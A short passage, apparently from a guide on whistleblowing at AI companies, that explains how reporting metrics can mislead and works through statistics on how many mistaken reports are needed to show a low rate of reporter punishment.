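Each of these figures can mislead. AIWI warns that a low number of reports is not necessarily good. A high number may consist mostly of complaints about pay, so safety concerns need to be counted separately. Reviewers can shorten the average time by closing difficult cases early. Complaints of retaliation may rise because retaliation is more common or because people have begun to trust the complaints process. In a small team, even a total of one may identify the reporter.

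AI companies could add the number of mistaken reports they treated as misuse, which would directly address Hanna's fear. But if a company received 38 mistaken reports and punished none of the reporters, the true rate of punishment could still plausibly be as high as 7.6%. That would be low enough for Hanna, but Omar's limit is about 0.25%. To show statistically that the rate was below that, the company would need more than 1,100 mistaken reports with no punishments.

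Few companies will have that many, so Omar will have to rely on the wording and on what he hears from colleagues. With the reporters' consent, his company could describe a few concerns that proved wrong, what it checked, and how the people who raised them are doing now. Omar would know that the company had chosen which stories to tell, but he could ask those colleagues whether the stories were true.
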